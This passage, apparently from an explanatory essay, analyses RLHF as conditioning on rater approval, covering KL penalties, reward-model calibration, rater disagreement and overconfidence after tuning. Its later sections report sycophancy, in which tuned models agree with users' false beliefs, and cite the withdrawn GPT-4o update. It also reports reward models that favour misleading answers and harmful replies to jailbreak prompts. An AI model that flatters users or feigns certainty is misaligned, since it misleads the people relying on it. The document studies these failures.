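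Another way to count is by rounds of the retraining process that Ferbach and colleagues study. With very large pools, each round of picking and retraining multiplies a text's probability by exp(r) and normalises, so t rounds have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/t. If people pick from pairs instead, the probability of "Sydney" reaches 0.496 after one round and 0.596 after two. Further rounds concentrate the model on its highest-scoring outputs, so in this example it eventually always answers "Sydney".

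Multiplying the raters' approval probabilities is valid only if their choices are independent given the text. Suppose that 70% of people always choose "Sydney" and 30% always choose "Canberra". Ten people drawn at random all choose "Sydney" with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. One person asked ten times chooses it every time with probability 0.7, because that person always gives the same answer. Conditioning on all ten of that person's picks therefore gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.609, the same as conditioning on one.

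In RLHF, however, the ten raters are imagined. One reward model makes one forecast, and using a penalty of β = 0.1 is equivalent to counting that forecast ten times, so any error in it applies to all ten raters. Suppose the 0.7 reflects uncertainty about the population, and the true share choosing "Sydney" is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. Averaging over both cases, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.0042 after ten matching picks. If the share is known to be 0.7, the probability is 0.0003, about a thirteenth as large. Wang and colleagues rely on a similar independence assumption when they combine rewards for different properties.

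Published penalties imply very different numbers of raters. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama-2-7B with β at 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which corresponds to one, two and ten raters. The exponents in the helpfulness runs by Wang and colleagues correspond to 7 to 49 raters who each prefer the answer to the reference. Fu and colleagues' penalty of 0.005 would require 200 raters. On the raw reward, 200 raters would multiply the odds of "Sydney" against "Canberra" by about 10⁷³, far more confidence than any set of votes could justify. All these counts assume that the scores are still the log-odds of votes, or a correct conversion of them, because rescaling the scores also changes the number of raters.

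Wang and colleagues introduce the exponent 1/β to control how strongly tuning favours good answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* describes the penalty as a "logit scale", which sets how sharply the model concentrates on the most acceptable answers. None of these researchers chose β by counting raters. The logit-scale description works for any positive β, but 1/β can be a number of raters only when it is a whole number, which excludes values such as β = 2.

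Xiao and colleagues suggest that r/β may be a better estimate of the true reward than r itself. Dividing by β would then correct a reward model whose gaps are too small. At β = 0.1, the corrected gap between "Sydney" and "Canberra" would be 8.47, which predicts that 99.98% of raters prefer "Sydney". Only 70% do, so this justification fails in the example. It could hold for a reward model that underestimates how much raters agree.

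### Targets without the base model's prior

Xiao and colleagues think that π* is the wrong target for questions of opinion. If 70% of people prefer one answer, they argue, a model that represents those people should give it 70% of the time. They call this *preference matching*, and its target is

π(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,z)), summed over all texts z.

In the two-city example this gives "Sydney" 0.7. At β = 1, the odds in π* are the base model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, so π* gives 0.7 only if the base model is evenly split. If the base model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.01, π* would give it 0.023, although raters preferred it by 7 to 3. Xiao and colleagues call this difference an "algorithmic bias", which remains even when the reward model is perfect. In extreme cases, a minority or even a majority opinion can practically disappear, which they call *preference collapse*.

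On the approval reading, this difference is the effect of the prior, which a survey of raters' choices would leave out. Xiao and colleagues require matching only for questions with no single correct answer, so they would not recommend it for a question about a capital city.

The model π that maximizes E[r(x,y) + R(π(y|x))] equals the matching target only if the penalty is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the maximum. The average of −log π is the *entropy* of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Adding entropy has the same effect as a KL penalty with β = 1 towards a model that gives every text the same probability. Preference matching is therefore the same Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior over texts.

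That prior works poorly for real language, because almost all strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model has learned little about them. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, another small open model, it wrote unnatural text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step.) They then restricted matching to texts to which the base model assigns a high enough probability and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

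The restricted method brought the tuned model closer to the reward model's preferences. For pairs of generated answers, the average KL divergence between the two models' preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The tuned models still did not match the reward model, and the test did not compare them with people's preferences.

Matching texts is also different from matching opinions. Suppose there are three equally popular ways to write the answer "Canberra" and only one way to write "Sydney", and raters prefer the "Sydney" text to each "Canberra" text by 7 to 3. The matching target gives "Sydney" a probability of only 7/16, or about 0.44. To match raters' opinions, a model would first have to group texts by the answer they give.

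*Beyond RLHF* starts from an ideal language model and assumes that raters' votes reflect it. If the ideal model gives two answers probabilities q and q', raters prefer the first with probability q^γ/(q^γ + q'^γ). The developer chooses γ, usually between 0 and 1. For the Australian votes, γ = 1 implies an ideal probability of 0.7 for "Sydney", and γ = 0.5 implies 0.845. The votes alone cannot determine which is right. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the same voting formula by maximising reward plus an entropy bonus and solving for the reward.

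Under this framework, developers should rely less on the base model as they collect more votes, letting β shrink towards zero. But RLHF with β near zero always gives the top-scoring answer, and a larger β keeps the model from learning the ideal distribution. *Beyond RLHF* adds an entropy term to correct this. If the assumption about voting is correct, the error relative to the ideal model then falls in proportion to one over the number of votes.

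A defender of the approval reading can reply that the votes estimate how likely a rater is to approve each text, and are not repeated evidence about which text somebody wrote. More votes therefore make the estimate more accurate, and β can stay at 1 however many votes the developers collect. The criticism is correct if developers want a model defined by the votes alone, but it is not an objection to reading π* as a posterior.

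### Win rates as rewards

Balashankar and colleagues keep the base model but use an answer's win rate against it as the reward, with ties counting as half. Here the reward model determines the result of each comparison, and it always ranks "Sydney" above "Canberra". "Sydney" has a win rate of 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8, and "Canberra" has 0.6/2 = 0.3. At β = 1, tuning on these win rates gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.524.

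Using the logarithm of the win rate as the reward instead gives (0.4 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3), or 0.64, the same as drawing two answers and keeping the better one. Balashankar and colleagues point out that a log-win-rate reward gives the same objective as methods that train a model to imitate best-of-n sampling. When no two answers have the same score, β = 1/(n − 1) corresponds to conditioning on an answer beating n − 1 random opponents. This event is clear, but a consistent judge decides each comparison, so "Sydney" would get 0.64 whether raters preferred it 51% or 99% of the time.

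Using the win rate itself as the reward, rather than its logarithm, also corresponds to conditioning on an event, though a less natural one. Suppose each draft faces a random number of opponents, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1/β. A draft with win rate w then goes undefeated with probability exp(−(1 − w)/β). This is proportional to exp(w/β), so conditioning on the draft being undefeated gives exactly the distribution that win-rate tuning aims for. Nobody runs such a tournament, but a developer could.

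Many systems draw several answers from the tuned model and show the user only the one that the reward model scores highest, so the text the user reads does not follow the tuned distribution, even if that distribution is exactly π*. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.609 and the system keeps the highest-scoring of three answers, the user sees "Sydney" 94% of the time. Balashankar and colleagues prove that developers can allow for this selection by transforming the reward before training. Their transformed rewards raised the win rates of the selected answers by 3 to 8%.

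## Whose approval the reward predicts, and how accurately

The approval events so far all relied on an example that assumes 70% of raters prefer "Sydney" and that the scores reflect this exactly. In practice, developers fit a reward model to a sample of votes from people who disagree, then use it to score texts that nobody has rated. The approval reading holds only if those scores give the odds of somebody's verdict.

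### Why the scores should be honest forecasts

The loss on votes is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that predicting the true probability minimises it on average. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a flexible network with enough votes should therefore predict the true probability of the next vote. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate if the true scores vary smoothly with a text's features.

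Their guarantee is weaker for the scores themselves, because a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 is a large error in log-odds. Mistaking 50% for 50.9% changes the score gap by 0.04, while mistaking 99% for 99.9% changes it by 2.3.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that a model is calibrated if it gives the true vote probability for every pair. But a calibrated model can still give the wrong probability for individual pairs. Suppose that raters see two wordings of the question about Australia equally often, and that 90% prefer "Sydney" under the first wording and 50% under the second. A model that predicts 70% for both is calibrated, because the votes average 70%. Its predictions lead to a posterior of 0.609 for "Sydney" under both wordings, when the posterior should be 0.857 under the first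 and 0.4 under the second.

To check calibration, researchers take pairs that the model did not train on and group them by score gap. In each group, they compare the higher-scoring answers' share of the votes with the model's forecast, σ(gap). If those answers win 124 of 200 votes on pairs with gaps near 0.847, their share is 62% and the forecast is 70%, an error of 8 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these absolute differences over all groups, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

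### Checks on real reward models

Bai, Jones and colleagues made this check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), on the Anthropic dialogue data that Wang and colleagues later used. For reward models trained only on helpfulness votes, the higher-scoring answer's win rate followed the curve σ(gap) very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness votes were slightly under-confident, meaning the higher-scoring answer won a little more often than the gap implied. Bai and colleagues concluded that the scores could be trusted as probabilities of human preference, at least for texts like the training data and people like their crowdworkers.

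Crowdworkers also indicated how strong each preference was, and the researchers dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference. The models' probabilities therefore describe only choices made by people with a fairly clear preference. The pool of crowdworkers was also small. When the researchers picked their regular workers, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data.

The reward models handled texts written by people poorly, because they had trained only on texts written by language models. On a separate set of comparisons, one model was confidently wrong about three pairs. In each, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. However, the labels in that set reflected the researchers' standard of honesty. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts closely, so they might have voted as the model predicted.

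Newer checks use less familiar texts, but their labels do not come from the pool whose votes the model learned. For *RewardUQ* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons with AI-made labels, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. They chose settings that kept the calibration error within 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench, models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters had errors below 0.1. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50% and tended to be slightly too confident elsewhere. An error of 0.1 can matter a good deal. If the model predicts 70% for "Sydney" and the true share is 60%, the correct posterior is 0.5, not 0.609.

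*WildReward* (2026) used half of a benchmark to fit two constants, a and b, so that σ(a · gap + b) matched how often the model chose correctly, then tested the fit on the other half. This kind of check can show that larger gaps go with more reliable choices, but not that the raw gap is a log-odds. If only the scale is wrong, a developer can correct for it by changing β. For example, if every gap is twice as large as it should be, doubling β gives the correct tuned distribution, but no choice of β can correct a model that overrates some texts and underrates others.

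*CHARM* (2025) looks for errors of that second kind. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on pairs of answers, gives each language model an Elo rating, and two models' ratings imply how often one should beat the other. Some models' answers won more often under the reward model than their ratings implied. But the comparison counts every pair as a strict win or loss, which can make a calibrated reward model look biased. If people prefer one model's answer 60% of the time on every prompt, a reward model that predicts exactly 60% scores that model's answer higher every time, so the comparison records a 100% win rate.

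Some researchers call reward models miscalibrated in a different sense. Balashankar and colleagues compared scores with their ranks among 100 base-model answers to the same prompt and found that the two often diverged. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry scores provide no trustworthy threshold for separating good answers from bad ones. A reward model could have both problems and still predict every vote correctly, because log-odds are different from ranks and the votes don't determine where zero falls on the score scale.

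### How far raters agree

If a share p of raters prefers one answer, two raters drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². With a 70 to 30 split, they agree 58% of the time. An 84 to 16 split on every pair would produce the 72.6% agreement found among InstructGPT's contractors. Contractors whose votes did not go into training agreed slightly more often, about 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

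Newer agreement rates cover a wider range. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons, while AI annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Replacing human raters with AI ones may therefore produce larger score gaps even though no human opinion has changed, and the reward then predicts a language model's choices.

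People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of 29 when their original preference had been slight. These samples are too small for precise estimates, and 17 of 29 is consistent with chance. The researchers then tested reward models only on the clearer preferences, much as Bai and colleagues had dropped the weakest ones.

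A 70 to 30 split between two responses gives a score gap of 0.847, whether every rater wavers and picks the more popular response 70% of the time, or 70% of raters firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the other. Asking the same raters again can distinguish the two cases, because wavering raters would repeat their choice 58% of the time and firm raters would always repeat it.

Raters' carelessness is another source of disagreement. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Humans Help LLMs* that reward modelling usually treats a recorded vote as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. They propose a more realistic model in which a rater judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. If η is 0.8, a true 70% preference for "Sydney" produces 66% of the votes, and the posterior falls from 0.609 to 0.564. A perfectly calibrated reward model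 would predict the 66%, because it forecasts votes, not considered opinions. Carelessness is hard to detect where opinion is evenly divided. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four common datasets, an expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 of a rater's votes to judge whether the rater was careful.

How developers combine votes also affects whose approval the reward predicts. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) measures calibration against a label drawn at random from the annotators' verdicts, since no single label is correct when annotators truly disagree. This suits the approval reading, in which one rater gives one verdict. If developers instead store the majority verdict of three raters, approval becomes a panel's decision, so "Sydney" wins 78.4% of the stored labels and its posterior rises to 0.708 even though the raters' opinions are the same.

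Reward models also seem to match human ratings less closely when people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the rank correlation between one 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores and human ratings was 0.246 on all 500 items, and 0.108 on the 325 with the most disagreement. Part of this drop may be arithmetical, since average ratings vary less from item to item when people disagree, which leaves less for any model to predict.

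### Pooled raters and the Borda count

Disagreement can also make the scores wrong, however many votes the developers collect. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects votes but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when hidden context is present, the fitted scores rank texts by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory that scores each text by its average probability of beating the alternatives.

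The reason lies in the loss. If every pair is equally likely to go to the raters, the scores at the minimum satisfy, for each text a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b), summed over all alternatives b.

The left side increases with r(a), so a text with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The scores have to reproduce each text's average win rate, but not its win rate against any particular opponent.

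Suppose raters compare three correct replies to the question about Australia: the bare word "Canberra", a one-sentence answer and a long history of the capital. Hurried readers, 60% of the pool, like the one-sentence answer best and the history least. Curious readers, the other 40%, like the history best and the bare word least.

| Pair | Hurried readers choose | Curious readers choose | Actual vote for the reply named first | Fitted prediction |
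|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence or bare word | sentence | sentence | 100% | 82% |
| Sentence or history | sentence | history | 60% | 78% |
| Bare word or history | bare word | history | 60% | 42% |

The average win rates are 80% for the sentence, 40% for the history and 30% for the bare word. The scores therefore rank them in that order, which neither group holds. They also predict that most raters prefer the history to the bare word, although 60% prefer the bare word. More votes would not fix this, because no three scores can produce all three vote shares.

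In RLHF, the compared answers usually come from the base model, so the average gives more weight to opponents that the base model writes often. The ranking can therefore depend on which drafts the raters saw as well as on what they prefer. If the base model wrote the one-sentence answer less than 20% of the time, the same raters would give the bare word a higher score than the history.

Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank texts by average utility if raters' departures from that average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every text. But in general, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Responses that mention the grant therefore score lower,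 although the information helps the minority far more than it inconveniences the majority. This is a serious problem if the reward is read as a measure of utility, but less serious if it is read only as a prediction of votes. Borda count also gives raters a reason to vote insincerely, and a reward model fitted to such votes would predict the raters' strategic choices rather than their opinions.

Differences in instructions can be hidden context too. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the Anthropic data, where some raters were told to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the model trained on both for 25.1%. When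 they trained a model to output a range of possible scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of that range, the rate fell to 13.4%.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single score with several reward functions, chosen so that the share of functions that prefer one text to another matches the share of annotators who do. If each of k functions copies the preferences of a randomly drawn annotator, the expected squared error in this share is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions keep the typical error within ten percentage points. In the example, one function for hurried readers and one for curious readers, weighted 60 to 40, reproduce every vote share exactly. Bayes' rule could then use the approval rate averaged over the two groups, which differs from the exponential of the single score that RLHF fits.

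### Preference cycles

Pooled votes can also form a cycle, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three texts A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single score can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself.

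Every rater has a definite opinion, but the three texts have the same average win rate, so the fitted scores are equal and predict an even split on every pair. Tuning therefore leaves the base model's relative probabilities for the three texts unchanged at any β.

A standard calibration check would miss this. *RewardUQ*, for instance, counts every pair in both directions, so a 67% vote for A over B also counts as a 33% vote for B over A. Pairs forecast at 50% then have an observed share of exactly 50%, and the calibration error is zero even though every forecast is wrong by 17 percentage points. The loss on votes does reveal the mistake, because it averages 0.693 per vote, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted each pair's vote share correctly.

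### Correct order without correct odds

A reward model only has to rank drafts correctly to pick the best one, so Sun and colleagues doubt that it also needs calibrated probabilities, which are harder to achieve. They compare reward models to other neural classifiers, which people use for their accuracy despite their overconfidence.

They therefore propose a simpler reward model that drops the pairing. A classifier sees one answer at a time and learns whether it won its comparison, and the log-odds of winning become its score. If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, this score is related to the usual one by

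log-odds that y wins ≥ r(x,y) − log E[exp(r(x,y'))],

where the average runs over y's random opponents. The inequality holds because the average of exp(r(y))/(exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))) over opponents is at least as large as the same expression with the average opponent strength in the denominator.

If the opponents come from the base model, the last term is log Z(x) at β = 1, and the right side equals log(π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)). The inequality then means that tuning multiplies a text's probability by at most its odds of beating a random draft. "Sydney" beats a random draft 62% of the time, so its odds are 1.63, and tuning multiplies its probability by 1.52. For "Canberra", the odds are 0.72 and the multiplier is 0.65. Using the classifier's log-odds as the reward would give "Sydney" a tuned probability of 0.600 instead of 0.609.

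The two scores nearly agree here, but putting the answers in the right order doesn't guarantee that. Scores of 0 for "Canberra" and 10 for "Sydney" also have the right order, yet at β = 1 they give "Sydney" a tuned probability of 0.9999. A likelihood has to carry more than the order, as the example of the office with the green ink shows. Someone who knows only that Ben uses green ink more often than Ann can conclude that the credence in Ben should rise above 0.4, but not how far. Benchmarks that count how often a reward model picks the preferred answer test only its ordering, so a high score on them gives little support to the approval reading.

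### A person, a pool or a forecast

The "rater" in the approval reading is better read as a random member of the rater pool, since the loss is lower when the model accurately predicts that person's next vote. It cannot be a particular person, because a person may answer differently when asked again and the pooled scores can rank texts in an order that nobody holds. The description of the pool has to include the instructions raters received, the drafts they compared and any rule for discarding weak preferences, because each changes the probability.

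However, the tuned distribution is computed from the model's forecast, not the pool's actual votes. Defining the rater as an imaginary voter who votes with the probabilities that the scores imply would make the forecast correct by definition, even for a reward model that had learned nothing about people. The rater would be as uninformative as the imaginary coin.

The reading describes people's approval only if "a rater" means a random member of the pool and the score is a fallible estimate of how that person would vote. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness results suggest that the estimate can be good when raters apply one criterion to familiar kinds of text. Tuning with a small β amplifies any error because it counts the same estimate many times. When the pool is divided in ways that one score cannot represent, tuning conditions the distribution on the approval of a hypothetical rater who matches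 nobody in the pool.

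## What the tuned probabilities say about the facts

Tuning on the votes of misinformed raters raises the probability of "Sydney" from 0.4 to 0.609, although nobody has learned anything new about Australia's capital. This is consistent with the approval reading, which does not treat 0.609 as the probability that Sydney is the capital. Informed raters are a more interesting test, because if they approve only true answers, one might expect a belief about their approval to also be a belief about the facts.

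### Raters who know the answer

Suppose every rater knows the capital of Australia and always votes for it. The reward model has learned from other questions that raters choose true answers, but its training data contained no votes on this one, so it has to predict which city they will choose. It gives "Canberra" a 60% chance, as the base model does. This agreement is plausible because developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model, so both start with the same knowledge.

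At β = 1, tuning gives "Canberra" a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and "Sydney" a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the tuned probability of "Canberra" is 0.36/0.52, or 0.692. At β = 0.1, it is 0.989. No rater has voted on this question, and the evidence available to both networks is still only what supported 60%, so a sensible credence that Canberra is the capital is still 0.6.

The general rule is short. Let p be the base model's probability for "Canberra" and L = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. The score gap between the two answers is the log-odds of the forecast vote, which here is also L. The formula for π* adds the gap, divided by β, to the base model's log-odds:

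tuned log-odds = L + L/β = (1 + 1/β) · L.

Tuning thus doubles the log-odds at β = 1 and multiplies them by 11 at β = 0.1, because the same uncertainty enters once through the prior and another 1/β times through the reward. With more than two answers, the tuned distribution is proportional to π0(y|x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β.

A thought experiment shows what the 0.692 measures. The base model writes an answer that only an informed rater sees and judges. Given the model's information, the text and the true capital are independent, which gives four cases.

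| | The capital is Canberra | The capital is Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| The text reads "Canberra" | 0.36, approved | 0.24, rejected |
| The text reads "Sydney" | 0.24, rejected | 0.16, approved |

Canberra is the capital in 60% of all cases, but 69.2% of approved texts read "Canberra". If a rater had approved the hidden text, her verdict would be evidence about Australia, and 69.2% would also be the right credence that Canberra is the capital. In RLHF, however, nobody has judged the text, and the tuned model still assigns the probability that would be right after an approval.

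At β = 0.1, the figure of 0.989 is wrong even for approved texts. Informed raters all give the same verdict, so the share of approved texts that read "Canberra" stays at 69.2% even after ten approvals. As before, the 0.989 results from counting one forecast as ten independent opinions.

This overconfidence helps a user who only wants a correct answer. If the base model gives its preferred answer a probability of 60% on many questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time, then sampling from the base model gives the right answer 52% of the time, the same rate as for the doctor who chose treatments at random. Sampling from the tuned model gives the right answer 53.8% of the time at β = 1 and 59.8% at β = 0.1. But a user who reads the tuned model's probability of 0.989 at β = 0.1 as the chance that the answer is true will be badly misled, since the preferred answer is still true only 60%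 of the time.

### Calibration before and after tuning

If real models behaved like this example, tuning would make them overconfident, and dividing all their log-odds by one constant would correct this. Early reports fit this pattern. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but less closely after post-training. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had reported similar overconfidence in a model tuned by RLHF, and changing the *temperature* corrected much of it. The temperature is the number that a model's log-probabilities are divided by before they are converted back into probabilities that add up to one. In the example with informed raters, a temperature of 1 + 1/β restores the base model's distribution exactly.

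Newer measurements show the same loss of calibration in recent open models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the letters A to D. The table gives the expected calibration error, measured against correct answers rather than votes.

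| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

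Training caused most of the increase in accuracy, about 13 percentage points on average, and putting the questions in a chat format added nearly 3 more. Double counting cannot be the only effect of training, because it raises every probability to the same power. That never changes which answer comes first, so it could not have made any model's top choice more accurate.

Post-training also includes fine-tuning on example answers, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of preference tuning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) came closer by comparing the base model Mistral-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on example answers, and that fine-tuned version after DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

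Because one answer can have many wordings, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Many post-trained models were not, and these were typically overconfident.

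Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training loss. Suppose a model assigns 70% to its top answer on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would lower the prediction loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower the loss. Preference tuning minimises a different quantity, so their theory gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards, though it does not rule it out.

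Preference tuning could produce overconfidence through double counting, but it is an inference that this happened in these models, and human approval is not the only possible cause. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers also worsens calibration, even though no human rates the answers. Such a reward favours certainty because a model earns the most on average by always giving the most likely answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which encourages confident guessing.

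Changing the temperature is a partial check, because one temperature can reverse double counting but not a change in the order of the answers. Tuning on the misinformed raters' votes gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.391, and no temperature can raise it above one half. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried temperature scaling on four models tuned with RLHF or DPO, chosen partly for their poor calibration. Scaling lowered the calibration errors from 0.14–0.20 to 0.06–0.11, a reduction of 42 to 60%. A common sharpening factor could explain the error that scaling removed, but not the rest.

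Xiao, Hou and colleagues blame preference collapse. In their account, a tuned model favours the winning text more strongly than people did, and this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one option whether or not it is correct. The example with informed raters fits this account, since the tuned model's 0.692 exceeds the forecast vote of 0.6. At β = 1, however, the tuned model in the example with misinformed raters gives "Sydney" 0.609, which is below the raters' 70%.

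Their most effective remedy was to fine-tune the models further on 3,000 exam questions with correct answers. This cut the errors to between 0.02 and 0.07 on similar questions and made all four models slightly more accurate. The correct answers supplied direct evidence about facts, while preference votes supply such evidence only indirectly, through the raters.

Sharpening would also make a model more sensitive to the wording of a question. If the base model gives an answer a probability of 55% under one phrasing and 45% under another, the rule for informed raters turns these into 90% and 10% at β = 0.1. Consistent with this, *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that differences between paraphrases made up a larger share of total uncertainty in the RLHF-tuned chat version of Llama 2 than in the base version.

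Asking a tuned model directly how sure it is does not solve the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an answer, either as their own earlier reply or as the user's, and asked whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. The question and answer were the same in both conditions, so this probability cannot be purely the model's credence about the facts.

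### Raters who prefer agreement

Raters may also reward something other than truth, and one well-studied case is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived how tuning changes the frequency of any feature of a text. Let g(x,y) be 1 if the text has the feature and 0 otherwise. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, their theorem is

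(frequency of g under π*) − (frequency of g under π0) = Cov(g(x,y), exp(r(x,y)/β)) / Z(x).

The covariance is over texts from the base model. It is positive when texts with the feature have a higher average exp(r/β) than texts without it.

Suppose a user writes, "I think the capital is Sydney", and let g be 1 for answers that agree and 0 otherwise. With approval rates of 0.7 for "Sydney" and 0.3 for "Canberra" and β = 1, the covariance of g with approval is 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.096. Dividing by Z = 0.46 gives 0.209, which is the rise in the probability of "Sydney" from 0.4 to 0.609. The theorem holds whatever the reward means, even if exp(r/β) is only a weight.

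For a yes-or-no feature, the covariance equals the base model's probability of agreeing, times its probability of not agreeing, times the difference between the two groups' average weights. Shapira and colleagues infer that a base model confident of the truth hardly becomes more sycophantic. This is correct under a strong penalty. At β = 1, a base probability of 1% for "Sydney" rises only to 2.3%. But under a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, it rises to 98%, because the weight for "Sydney" is then nearly 4,800 times the weight for "Canberra".

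They next trace the effect to the votes. They consider pairs of answers drawn from the base model, where one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they compute the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average these log-odds across pairs. If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, this average equals the mean score of the agreeing answers minus the mean score of the correcting ones. When the average is positive, a small amount of tuning increases sycophancy.

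This differs from counting how often agreement wins. A few agreeing answers that lose almost every comparison can have log-odds so negative that they outweigh many narrow wins. Stronger tuning can also reverse the direction of the change, because the highest scores then matter more than the average. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. The corrections average 0.5, so tuning at β = 10 increases agreement. At β = 1, the tuning is stronger, and the corrections that score 5 gain enough probability to reduce agreement.

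Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions that included a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and scored them with three public reward models. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the highest-scoring of N answers was picked, increasing N made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

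The 30 to 40% figure is a rough estimate. The paper acknowledges that the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging tone rather than to agreement, because the two groups of answers came from different instructions. One of its sample prompts also asks for a favourite colour, so there is no factual mistake to correct. But the direction of the later change matched the score gap, as the theory requires.

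Raters can favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens when a user gives a thumbs-up. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

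The case fits the conjecture but does not test it, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. It also shows why a real approval event can be poor evidence about facts. A thumbs-up, like a heart emoji, is an actual verdict on a single text. But people who ask a factual question often do not know the answer, so their thumbs-up is better evidence of how the answer struck them than of whether it was true.

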